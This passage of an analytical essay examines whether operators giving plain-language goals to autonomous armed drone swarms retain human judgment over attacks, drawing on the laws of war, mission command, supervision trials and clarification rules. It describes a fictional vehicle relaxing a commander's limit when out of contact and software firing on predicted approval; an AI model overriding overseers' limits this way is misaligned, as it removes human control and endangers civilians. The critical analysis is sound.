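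The programme is moving towards broader orders. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's solicitation for the next round called for swarms of at least four drones and "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including targeting missions under the heading "Find, Fix, Finish". The solicitation called for both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command", which are compatible only if a person can command an attack without choosing its targets.

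### The case against

The main argument that a person can't do this comes from the law of armed conflict. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Drones guarding a river are therefore attacking when they fire. Article 51 forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts these basic duties.

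The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who plan or decide on an attack must verify its targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians.
2. They can do neither without facts about the particular targets.
3. An operator gives a goal-level order before those facts exist.
4. Therefore the order alone cannot contain the judgment that the law requires.

The law places these duties on people, but there is some dispute about what follows. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires weapons and methods to comply with existing rules, so if an autonomous weapon passes its legal review, Trabucco sees little reason to treat human control as a further legal duty. Trabucco is right about the wording of the treaties, but the argument depends only on the duty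 to verify and weigh, and the people who review a weapon cannot check the vehicles that will reach the ford at three in the morning. Trabucco also says attackers already have a legal duty to gather information about the target and its surroundings, which is most of what the argument depends on.

A better reply to the argument is that the attack is larger than a single strike. Britain, Germany and several other states declared on joining the protocol that they would judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If a night's defence of the river is one attack, the operator can plan it and do the weighing at dusk. This is reasonable for a two-minute barrage but much less so for nine hours of defence. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive,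 so somebody has to be in a position to notice. Article 51 also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a village, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as if they were one.

An attacker can sometimes verify targets from facts about the place, without facts about each particular target. If an enemy tank battalion is alone in a desert, an attacker can know that anything shaped like a tank is a tank and that no civilian is near it, without knowing which tank will come over the ridge first.

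How well such weapons identify targets depends on what else is in the area. Suppose recognition software marks 95 per cent of tanks correctly and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a valley with ten tanks and ten lorries, it would mark 9.5 tanks and 0.1 lorries on average. On a road with two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, the same software, given the same order, would mark 1.9 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it marked would be civilian. An operator who knows the software's error rates but not the traffic can't tell which case applies.

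Some facts also apply only to one vehicle at one moment. A tank's crew may be climbing out with their hands up, or the tank may have broken down or be leaving. These facts change either the legality of a strike or its military value, and an operator cannot learn them from knowing the area at dusk.

The third premise, about timing, holds for the river order but not for every order that states a goal, because it depends less on the wording than on what the operator can see when giving the order. An operator who is watching a column of tanks on a clear road and says "stop them reaching the bridge" has named no targets, but can see the tanks and could list them if asked.

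The conclusion therefore holds for the river at night, but it depends on the word "alone". The operator may still make the judgment later, or someone else may have made it already. Defences of goal-level orders differ mainly in who they say makes the judgment and when.

### Commanders have always given goals

Generals do not choose individual tanks as targets either. Most Western armies teach mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. The practice dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army and is now NATO's main philosophy of command. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. It seems odd to let a colonel tell a captain to hold a river until morning but forbid giving a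 machine the same order.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop this into an alternative to meaningful human control in a later work with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*. In their view, control suits a machine that a person supervises closely, while command suits one that acts on its own within a commander's intent. They argue that close control is unreliable because an enemy can jam the link, and that it wastes the speed armies buy autonomous systems for. They also want accountability to rest on the whole unit, with its training and rules, instead of on one person's ability to override a machine.

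They illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in natural language, to take a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle repeats the mission back. When dust makes it too visible, it slows down and adds 2 or 3 per cent, which it may do without asking. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

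This conversation, with its options, readback and numerical limit, is far more careful than the river order. Even so, the machine relaxed the limit as soon as the commander was out of reach. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and with a stable patient and two percentage points at stake it probably is. But a limit protects nobody if the machine may relax it for the sake of the mission. With the link jammed, drones with the same freedom could put stopping the last tank ahead of the 500-metre limit around the village.

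The comparison with human command also leaves out the captain's role. A colonel can order the river held without verifying any targets because the captain or a lieutenant will look at the ford before anyone fires. Under Article 57, that officer is one of the people who decide on the attack. Mission command has therefore always relied on a second human judgment, made closer to the target. Once software replaces the captain, nobody makes that second judgment, even though the colonel gives the same order. Human judgment can be even further removed from the target, because Hepworth and colleagues also envisage the first machine dividing its mission into parts and delegating them to other machines.

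They acknowledge part of this problem. In a table that draws on an earlier assessment, they rate machines against the principles of mission command. They answer "No" for mutual trust, "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, and a plain "Yes" only for competence and accepting risk. They substitute the commander's confidence in the machine for trust. Confidence is a good reason to use a weapon, but it doesn't mean the weapon can weigh civilian harm, since soldiers also have confidence in a reliable fuse.

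Saying that a machine "may not" exercise judgment can mean two things. One is that the machine might be unable to, which is a question for testing, and the answer could change. Frightened, tired gunners also judge badly, and current language models can consider far more context than software that only matches shapes. If trials showed that drones mistook fewer ambulances for troop carriers than gunners did, people in ambulances would have reason to prefer the drones.

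The other meaning is that a machine isn't allowed to make this judgment for anyone, however skilled it becomes. Unlike a human subordinate, software can't hold legal duties, refuse an unlawful order or stand trial in its own right, so better accuracy doesn't answer the objection. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people still design and deploy the machine, so there is always a chain of responsibility. That may well settle who answers for a wrongful strike, but it doesn't show that anyone judged the strike before it happened.

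### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes that people make the judgment early and thoroughly. The idea comes from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have been able to write advance care directives, which state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt suggests an "advance control directive" for periods when people can't direct a weapon because events move too fast or because they move so slowly that nobody could stay alert.

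A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would rehearse the mission at a speed that people can follow, slowing down a battle that lasts seconds and speeding up a patrol that lasts weeks. The document would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must log. Devitt claims that any justified use of an autonomous weapon ought to have such a document, but not that having one makes every autonomous weapon acceptable.

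This answers the argument better than the appeal to tradition does, because somebody would think about ambulances and surrendering crews before the attack. But it is hard to reconcile with conversational tasking. Devitt expects orders for autonomous systems to be more analytical than orders for people, and to spell out many more options and decision paths, because human subordinates can interpret a short order and a machine may not do so safely. The river order, at fourteen words, could at most select a directive that other people had prepared. Those people would then have made most of the judgments, and the operator would need to know what the directive contained.

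Writing permissions in advance is also much harder than writing prohibitions. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts could make a strike wrong, such as a red cross on the vehicle, a crew on foot or people in a nearby building. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways. A directive that tells the drones to hold fire if any of the ten is present allows an attack in only one of those combinations, and a commander can understand it in a minute. A directive that weighs the facts against each other has to give sensible results in all 1,024. Even the simple rule depends on good sensors. If the drones get each fact right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, they get all ten right only about 90 per cent of the time.

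Devitt admits there is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and real cases differ from the ones patients imagined. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a person, can be confined to a few functions and will not change its mind. But directives failed in medicine because of unforeseen cases, and a machine is no better prepared for those cases because its decisions stay fixed.

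Two further differences weaken the analogy. A patient who signs a directive accepts risks to their own body, whereas the villagers have agreed to nothing. The directive is also meant to guide relatives and doctors, who apply it to what they see at the time. When a drone acts alone, no person judges how the order applies to the situation.

### Judgment spread over a weapon's life

A third defence is that human control consists of a series of judgments rather than one decisive moment. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* attributes these judgments to designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and decide what the operator's screen will show. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can restrict it to a defined area, category of target and time period. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary. On this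 view, operators may have the least control of the three because they are prone to fatigue and overload, and a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

The Modern War Institute article illustrates this with an imaginary strike. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The article focuses on the developers and on the planner who allowed the drone to strike in remote areas without an operator's answer, whereas most people would ask whether the operator had control.

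An investigation should look at the planning stage, because the planner had days to consider what the drone should do if nobody replied, while the operator had seconds. But that doesn't mean the planner decided on this attack. The planner made a decision about remote areas in general, the developers made one about vehicles in general, and the operator, the only person considering this vehicle, had not finished. General judgments don't add up to a judgment about a particular case, and the article itself denies that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

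Still, the earlier judgments can make the last one far easier, or occasionally unnecessary. For example, a designer can make the system refuse any order that lacks an end time, and a commander can keep the weapon away from roads with civilian traffic. Modern War Institute names open sea, deserts and forests as places where an autonomous weapon poses less risk to civilians. A commander who knows that only enemy tanks are present there may have done most of the verifying before any tank appears.

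### The river order with and without limits

Limits on area, time and type of target are the most convincing reply to the argument, because they weaken its premise about timing. If an order covers a small area for a short time, the facts have little chance to change between the operator's decision and the strike.

Suppose under the original order the drones watch a strip of land ten kilometres long and four wide, from nine in the evening until six in the morning. That is 40 square kilometres for nine hours, or 360 square-kilometre-hours. If one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every hour, and the software misclassifies 1 per cent of them as armour, it will mark 3.6 civilian vehicles as targets during the night. The order does not require the drones to check with anyone before firing at them.

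A limited version might be: "For the next hour, attack tanks heading for the ford inside the marked square. Hold fire if anyone on foot or any other kind of vehicle is within 150 metres. Show me everything else." The square covers one square kilometre and lies outside the no-go area. With the same traffic and the same software, the expected number of civilian vehicles wrongly marked falls to 0.01 for each order. If the operator gives a similar order every hour for the ford and for the more distant bridge, the total for the night is 0.18, a twentieth of the original figure. The 150-metre rule should further reduce wrongful strikes.

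The operator is also better informed, which is harder to measure but matters more. Before each order, the operator can check the square to see whether the road is empty, whether families are sheltering in the barn and whether the enemy has started to withdraw. That information is at most an hour old when a drone attacks, rather than six hours old at three in the morning. If the ground is empty and the road is closed, it is fair to say that the operator has judged the attack even without seeing the tank, but on a busy road, information can become outdated in far less than an hour.

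The change from "armoured vehicles" to "tanks" also matters because armies use some armoured troop carriers as ambulances. The M113, an American tracked carrier, exists in both versions, and the two look much alike from above. Under the limited order, the software refers every such vehicle back to the operator. But this works only if the software applies the same definition of "tank" all night. DefenseScoop reports that the March solicitation for Swarm Forge asked for "in-field learning" that could adjust confidence thresholds and classification types during a mission. Suppose such an adjustment raised the share of tanks that the software found from 95 to 99 per cent, but also raised the share of other vehicles it mistook for tanks from 1 to 5 per cent. On the road with two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it would now mark about two tanks and ten civilian vehicles. An operator who knowingly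 made this change would be making a new decision about whom to attack, but if the software made it, the order would cover vehicles that the operator never meant to include.

Limits of this kind cannot solve the case of the bridge 400 metres from the nearest house, because any useful square around it would overlap the no-go area and villagers may use the road at any hour. The operator can instead divide the order in two. In the first part, the operator tells the drones to watch the bridge, track whatever approaches and get into position, but does not authorise an attack. If armour appears, the operator looks at it and decides whether to say "destroy this vehicle". This keeps much of what makes plain-language goals attractive, since the software still does the searching and positioning, and it leaves the decision to use force until there is a specific vehicle to assess.

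This approach has military disadvantages. With hourly orders for two crossings, an operator who may have other work must give an order every half hour on average, and Newsroom America reports that reducing operators' workload is one of the orchestrator programme's aims. Jamming is a more serious problem. If the link fails at ten past two, the order for the ford runs out at three, and after that the drones must let tanks cross. A commander who can't accept this will want an order that lasts until morning, and so will have to accept attacks on vehicles that no person has judged. The guidance for the American contest at least requires the system to show operators realistic information about communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense quotes it. For the river, that means showing which orders are still in force, when each one ends and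 what the drones will do if they receive no further orders.

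## What trials show about supervising many vehicles by speech and text

Hourly orders for the ford protect people only if the operator looks at the ground before giving each one. Looking takes time, which the operator must divide among twelve drones. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent more than twenty years testing whether speech saves some of that time and how many vehicles one person can supervise. Most of their trials predate language models but are still the best evidence available, because they measured what people did. Much of the recent work on language models tests only the software or records which interface people say they like.

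### Speaking or pressing buttons

US Air Force researchers Williamson, Draper and Calhoun (2005), in *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain*, compared speech with conventional manual input for tasks at a simulated control station for uncrewed aircraft. They concluded that speech technology clearly benefits the military if engineers apply it properly. In a flight demonstration with several aircraft, operators who could speak their commands also reacted significantly faster to events because they could skip menu steps.

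The advantage of speech disappeared in a job that already involved a lot of talking. Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, had participants supervise three uncrewed aircraft and two helicopters on a simulated flight to land troops. Participants classified aerial photographs, watched for instrument warnings and answered radio calls. They entered their responses by touch, voice or a mixture of the two. They did better on every task, reported less workload and felt more aware of the situation with touch or the mixture than with voice alone.

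Levulis and colleagues advise caution with voice control where users share communication channels, because a person can't easily dictate to a computer while answering a pilot, though they can touch a screen while listening to the radio. Speech therefore probably suits a soldier whose hands are on a rifle better than an officer in a command post following two radio nets. The choice of operator also matters. Spatial ability correlated at 0.75 with the number of photographs a participant classified, accounting for more than half of the variation between people.

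Operators' preferences are a poor guide to their accuracy. In an experiment on labelling surveillance video, participants chose speech for every label when they had the option, and several said it let them concentrate on the task. They may also have been faster, but a smaller share of their labels was correct. US Army tests comparing continuous speech recognition with manual input found a similar trade-off between speed and errors.

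### Calling plays

How much an operator can achieve with one spoken command depends on what the software can do. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people share work with automation, proposed that operators delegate to machines by calling "plays", as a quarterback in American football calls a rehearsed set of moves by name. An operator might call "air surveillance" and name a building, and the software would pick an aircraft and plan a route around any no-fly zones. The operator could also specify details, such as which sensor to use.

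A play differs from an open-ended order because engineers and operators settle its meaning before the mission. A language model can't turn "air surveillance at the flight line" into an attack by filling a gap in the wording. A play for holding a river crossing could also require a distance from the village, as a menu could. But the operator can only call plays that are on the list, and no list covers everything that happens in a war.

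The Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a control station that let operators call every play by mouse, touchscreen or speech. A single operator at a time used it to defend a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. In the first experiment, six operators completed a 20-minute mission with six vehicles. In the second, eight operators with military experience each ran four one-hour missions with twelve vehicles, some of them armed. They used IMPACT for two of the missions and a baseline system without plays for the other two.

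Plays helped operators, who scored better on several measures of mission performance and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks with IMPACT. However, operators in the second experiment used speech to call only three of their 388 plays.

The main reason was that the recogniser made frequent errors. It got about 23 per cent of words wrong even in phrases it was built to accept, and 34 per cent across everything operators said. The operators were at an indoor workstation, with a headset microphone and a pedal that controlled when the system listened. At the lower error rate, if errors fall independently on each word, the fourteen-word river order would come through intact about one time in forty. Modern recognisers are far better, but even one that gets 99 words in 100 right would get at least one word wrong in about one such order in eight. An error in "away" would matter much more than an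 error in "the".

The system required operators to confirm each play, but two of those who spoke their plays went on to call others while the spoken ones were still unconfirmed. As a result, spoken plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete. An operator who says "stay away from the village" and turns to something else before confirming the command could likewise leave the no-go area unset.

Operators gave orders by clicking and used speech more for asking questions. Their commander sometimes sent queries by chat, such as how long it would take to get vehicles to a gate for a show of force, and operators mostly asked the system aloud, even though it recognized speech poorly. This is nearly the reverse of how most people picture voice control, but it makes sense because a misheard order can send a vehicle to the wrong place, while a misheard question usually produces an odd answer and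 wastes a few seconds.

In IMPACT, a separate sensor operator interpreted the pictures and passed on the findings by chat or radio, so the operators supervising the vehicles did not judge targets. The results therefore concern moving vehicles around a base, but an operator at the river would also have to judge targets.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a quantity called fan-out. Suppose a vehicle can work acceptably for a time NT (neglect time) before it needs attention, and each interaction with the operator takes a time IT (interaction time). While the first vehicle is working alone, the operator can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first one back gives

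N = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can operate unattended for 300 seconds and each interaction takes 30, one person can supervise 11 drones. If each interaction includes checking a target and takes 100 seconds, the number falls to 4. The operator could supervise all 12 drones at the river with 100-second interactions only if each drone could operate unattended for 1,100 seconds, or more than 18 minutes.

The formula also shows that speech helps more with routine interactions than with target checks. If speaking an order instead of clicking through menus saves five seconds, IT for routine interactions falls from 30 seconds to 25, and the operator can supervise 13 drones instead of 11. For target checks, IT falls from 100 seconds to 95, and the operator can still supervise only 4. Operators spend most of a target check looking and thinking, and entering orders faster doesn't shorten that time.

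Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that vehicles also have to wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed that this one needs help. If WT stands for the average wait, the formula becomes

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A wait of 20 seconds reduces the number of drones from 11 to 7. Target checks make the queue longer, and a wait of 50 seconds reduces the number from 4 to 3.

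Even the corrected formula uses averages, and events in a fight are not evenly spaced. If four drones each report a possible target at once and each check takes 100 seconds, the operator gets to the last one after five minutes. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour would travel three kilometres in that time. Simulations of teams of operators suggest that those with spare capacity can outperform those working at their limit. Fan-out is best treated as an upper limit that a sensible commander would stay well below.

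Experimental estimates vary widely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed studies of single operators with several vehicles, including these:

| Vehicles | What the operator did | Number per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | Controlled navigation and sensors, with reliable automation | 2 |
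| Combat aircraft that proposed their own plans | Accepted, rejected or replaced each plan | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Managed the mission with decision aids | 5 |
| Munitions that search an area for targets | Set high-level goals | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Managed the mission only | 12 |

One operator can supervise more vehicles when the operator has less to do for each, so an operator with eight search munitions isn't four times as capable as one with two reconnaissance aircraft. The eight munitions were supposed to detect targets and choose among themselves which one would attack, and Cummings and colleagues note that no munition in service could do this at the time. In one set of trials, operators performed well at a slow tempo whatever decision aids they had, but their performance fell when a faster tempo gave them more to do.

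Safeguards also reduce the number of drones one operator can supervise. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose a language interface with three separate layers of AI. One turns the operator's words into commands, another finds the described object in the drone's video, and a third gives each drone its own position. The operator can inspect the result of each layer, and so can tell a misheard word from a misidentified car. The design is good, but if each inspection takes ten seconds and an order needs all three, an interaction that took 30 seconds takes 60, and the number of drones falls from 11 to 6. An armed force that buys such software to use fewer operators will be tempted to remove the inspections, which would raise the calculated fan-out.

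### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest public test took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an American army base with a mock town for urban training. It was the final field exercise of OFFSET, a swarm tactics programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for advanced technology. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

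One "swarm commander" at a time sent small drones and ground robots through the town to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. The commander worked in a separate building with no view of the robots, wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town, and gave orders with hand controllers, not by speech. The exercise is still relevant because commanders delegated much as an orchestrator's user would. They launched plans the team had already written, added tactics as information came in, and usually let the software choose which robots to use. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback.

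Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores reached that level. This is 3.1 per cent, or about half an hour in seventeen. (Adams and colleagues print 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the normal scores alone.)

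The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, when distinguished visitors were watching, the commander launched as many robots as possible and kept them moving for 35 minutes. In that time, 16 per cent of the scores showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came shortly after the visitors left, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. An accurate answer to a spoken question might have helped with that, but an easier way of giving orders would not have helped much.

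In interviews, the two commanders described other difficulties. One felt "red lined" when the automatic assignment of robots couldn't be trusted and every vehicle had to be picked by hand. At another time, position reports ran at least half a minute late, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A workload score is a poor safeguard against this, because a person who has lost track of the robots may feel calm. Both commanders also said talking to teammates added to their work. One complained of a colleague who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks. An orchestrator that talks too much could have the same effect.

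The headline result has several weaknesses. It comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues replaced measurements of visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single large aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job consists mostly of looking. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. On visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes and passed 100 only later, after the team had added simulated vehicles. The biggest swarm, with 140 real robots and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders.

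For weapons, target identification matters more than any of these. DARPA marked people and objects in the town with printed square codes that a camera could read easily. The software looked up each code in a table that listed it as a hostile fighter, a non-combatant or a bomb, so it never had to tell an armoured ambulance from a similar-looking troop carrier. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. They expect that even a few live video feeds would increase it, and earlier exercises had found such feeds of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the radio links unreliable. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can keep about a hundred robots busy, but it did not test whether that person would notice a wrong target.

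### Trials of language-model interfaces

Language models solve one of IMPACT's problems, the fixed vocabulary of 322 words that operators had to learn. With current models, an operator can phrase an order in almost any way and the software will produce some interpretation of it. Meszaros, Chandarana and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Speech-based Natural Language Interface for UAV Trajectory Generation* that natural language makes machines easier to use for people without special expertise.

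Researchers have tested the supervision of many vehicles by speech and text mainly without operators. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) covers 255 simulated reconnaissance missions with up to five drones, four types of incident and three different AI models. It rightly reports mission success separately from false alarms in individual video frames, because a mission can succeed while the software repeatedly flags things that aren't there. But no people took part, and the paper presents its implications for operators as hypotheses. Krishnan and Ting offer a proposal without test results. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) mentions an earlier system that let operators communicate with a drone team through a language model, and notes that the system's developers ran no human studies.

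In trials that involved people, the participants often only watched. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional experience of drones or robots watched clips of drones carrying out tasks under different control systems, then said which they preferred. They preferred the new language-model system to the other language-model methods, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. They liked it less on complex tasks, where it was slow to respond. These findings are useful to designers, but the participants gave no orders, so they couldn't discover that a drone had misunderstood one.

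*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) comes closer to real supervision. Participants monitored a simulated drone mission to assess casualties, responded to prompts and compared a basic interface with one that had an AI assistant. They then rated their mental demand, effort, frustration and confidence, and the clarity of the assistant's language. Each session included about five minutes of training and five minutes of work, which is too short to show how fatigue would affect an operator during a nine-hour night at the river. The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret, because an assistant that makes operators more confident helps only if they are also right more often.

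The clearest recent figures on how workload changes with fleet size come from an interface that doesn't use language. *FleetScape* (2026) reports a trial in which pilots supervised inspection drones through a mixed-reality model of the site. As the fleet grew from 5 drones to 10 and then 15, average workload on a ten-point scale rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3. Pilots felt less aware of what was happening, and each drone got less done, with the larger drop coming between 10 and 15. Individuals differed a lot, so the averages are a poor guide to what a particular operator can handle. These were inspection flights with no enemy and nobody to shoot, yet workload was already climbing before the fleet reached the size of the one at the river.

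Good evidence on noise and stress is also missing. Noise readings taken during work in the OFFSET command room averaged about 61 decibels, which is roughly the level of normal conversation and much quieter than what soldiers will hear under fire.

### Easier input and better judgment

Conversational control could improve decisions indirectly, because an operator who spends less time on menus can spend more time looking at targets. In the fan-out example with 11 drones, cutting each interaction from 30 seconds to 25 gives the operator 50 free seconds in every round of visits, which is half the time needed for one target check. But the commander could instead use the saving to add two more drones, which would leave the operator no free time. Given the Pentagon's shortage of operators, adding drones seems more likely.

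The few trials in which people had to judge what they saw give the argument little support. Participants labeled video less accurately when they used speech, and voice control made participants worse at classifying photographs. When novices checked targets using simulated vehicles' sensors, they did better with one vehicle than with several. None of these participants had to decide whether to use force, let alone whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

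A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Two groups of trained operators would each supervise twelve simulated drones, one group by conversation and the other with a map and buttons. The software would propose attacks, including some on ambulances or on vehicles with civilians nearby. Researchers would count how often operators stopped a wrongful attack and how often they blocked a lawful one. They would need both counts because an operator who blocked every attack would stop all the wrongful ones. They could also ask operators to say what the weapon was about to hit and why.

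To show reliably that an interface cuts the share of wrongful proposals that operators approve from 10 to 5 per cent, researchers would need about 430 wrongful proposals for each group of operators, and more if some operators are consistently better than others. They could collect these in a few days by making half of all proposals wrongful, but operators would soon learn to suspect everything. If a more realistic one in fifty were wrongful, each group would have to judge 21,500 proposals. At one every two minutes, that would take about 720 hours of supervision per interface, compared with the 17 hours behind OFFSET's workload results.

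## When the system should ask a question instead of acting

An operator who blocks a wrongful attack may be correcting a mistake the software made hours earlier, when it chose one interpretation of an ambiguous order. The software could have prevented the mistake by asking the operator what the order meant. For example, "Stay away from the village" doesn't specify a distance, which the operator could have given in two words.

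A clarifying question and a confirmation prompt can sound alike because the operator must respond to both before anything happens. A clarifying question, such as "How far from the village should the drones stay?", asks for something the operator meant but left unsaid. A confirmation prompt, such as "Plan ready, three crossings covered. Approve?", asks for assent to a finished plan. The operator can approve that plan without learning that the software chose 500 metres, whereas answering the question requires thinking about the distance. A wording such as "I'll keep 500 metres from the village, all right?" falls in between. It shows the operator that the distance was left open but also suggests a number, which a busy operator may accept without considering it.

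Almost every word of an order is open to some doubt, and a system that asked about each one would be useless, so designers need a rule for when the system should ask.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

The standard rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting on a wrong reading exceeds the cost of asking. If p is the chance that the reading is wrong, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of the question, the system should ask when

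p × L > C

Suppose the software has taken "the river" to mean the ford and one bridge, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator also meant the second bridge. If the operator did mean it, leaving it unguarded would be a loss (L) of 100 points. Interrupting the operator to ask carries a penalty (C) of 2 points. The expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which is more than 2, so the system should ask. The break-even chance of a misreading is C/L, or 2 per cent.

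This version of the rule assumes that the software would otherwise act on its preferred reading, but it might have a safer option, such as guarding both bridges without asking. If guarding an extra bridge only ties up two drones, a loss of 1 point, the expected loss from guarding both is 0.9, and the software should do that without interrupting the operator. But if those drones may fire on whatever crosses, guarding the wrong bridge could do as much harm as neglecting the right one, and asking is again worthwhile. The software should therefore compare asking with the best action it could take without asking. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call the quantity expected regret, meaning how much an agent stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of with full information.

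*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for language models. For each question it might ask, the software estimates how likely each answer is and how well it could act after hearing it. It averages these values, weighted by likelihood, then subtracts the value of acting at once and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero.

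The procedure takes account of the stakes, which a simple confidence threshold ignores. A system set to ask whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure would treat a 10 per cent doubt about the drones' formation the same as one about the bridge. If a wrong formation loses only 5 points, the expected loss is 0.5 points, which is too small to justify interrupting the operator. Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on tasks that included guessing animals, where a right answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing diseases, where it earned 10. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

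People seem to follow a rough version of the rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 120 participants to imagine being told, for example, to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, or to break down a door with a sledgehammer. Participants were much more inclined to ask a question when there were two possibilities instead of one, but a third made no further difference. They were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would do more damage, though this effect was smaller.

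The weak point of the formula is p, because the model usually has to estimate it. Dong and colleagues prompt the model for its probabilities. Suppose the true chance that the operator meant the second bridge is 10 per cent but the model puts it at 1 per cent. The model then calculates an expected loss of 1 point, less than the 2 points for asking, so it goes ahead and the operator never learns there was any doubt. Over 100 such orders, the system would save 200 points by not interrupting the operator and lose 1,000 through mistakes. An error in L does similar damage. If L counts lost bridges but not dead villagers, the software will treat the distance from the village as unimportant. Somebody has to choose these numbers before the mission, which is a moral decision even if it takes the form of a software setting.

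The rule also covers only whether the system pursues what the operator meant, not whether a person has decided on an attack. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value as information unless the answer would change the software's beliefs, its authorisation or the worth of its later actions. For weapons, authorisation matters most. The software might be 99.9 per cent sure that the operator would approve an attack on the tank at the ford. With the same numbers as before, the expected loss from not asking would be 0.1, and under the rule the software would fire. But if a person must decide on each specific attack, the software has no authority to fire until that person answers, however predictable the answer is. Designers can use the ask-or-act rule to interpret orders, but if they also use it for permission to fire, they replace the operator's decision with a prediction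 of it.

### Robots that ask for help

One way to deal with an overconfident model is to check its confidence against its past performance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's results on solved examples to decide how many possible answers to keep open. Their robots handled food and kitchenware. In one scenario, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

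The method has five steps:

1. Engineers collect a calibration set, in this case about 400 situations, each with an instruction and the correct action.
2. For each situation, the language model writes four candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Engineers choose a target, such as 85 per cent. They find the confidence level that the correct action reached in about that share of the calibration set, and this becomes the threshold.
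4. In a new situation, the software keeps every candidate whose confidence is at or above the threshold.
5. If one candidate remains, the robot acts. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

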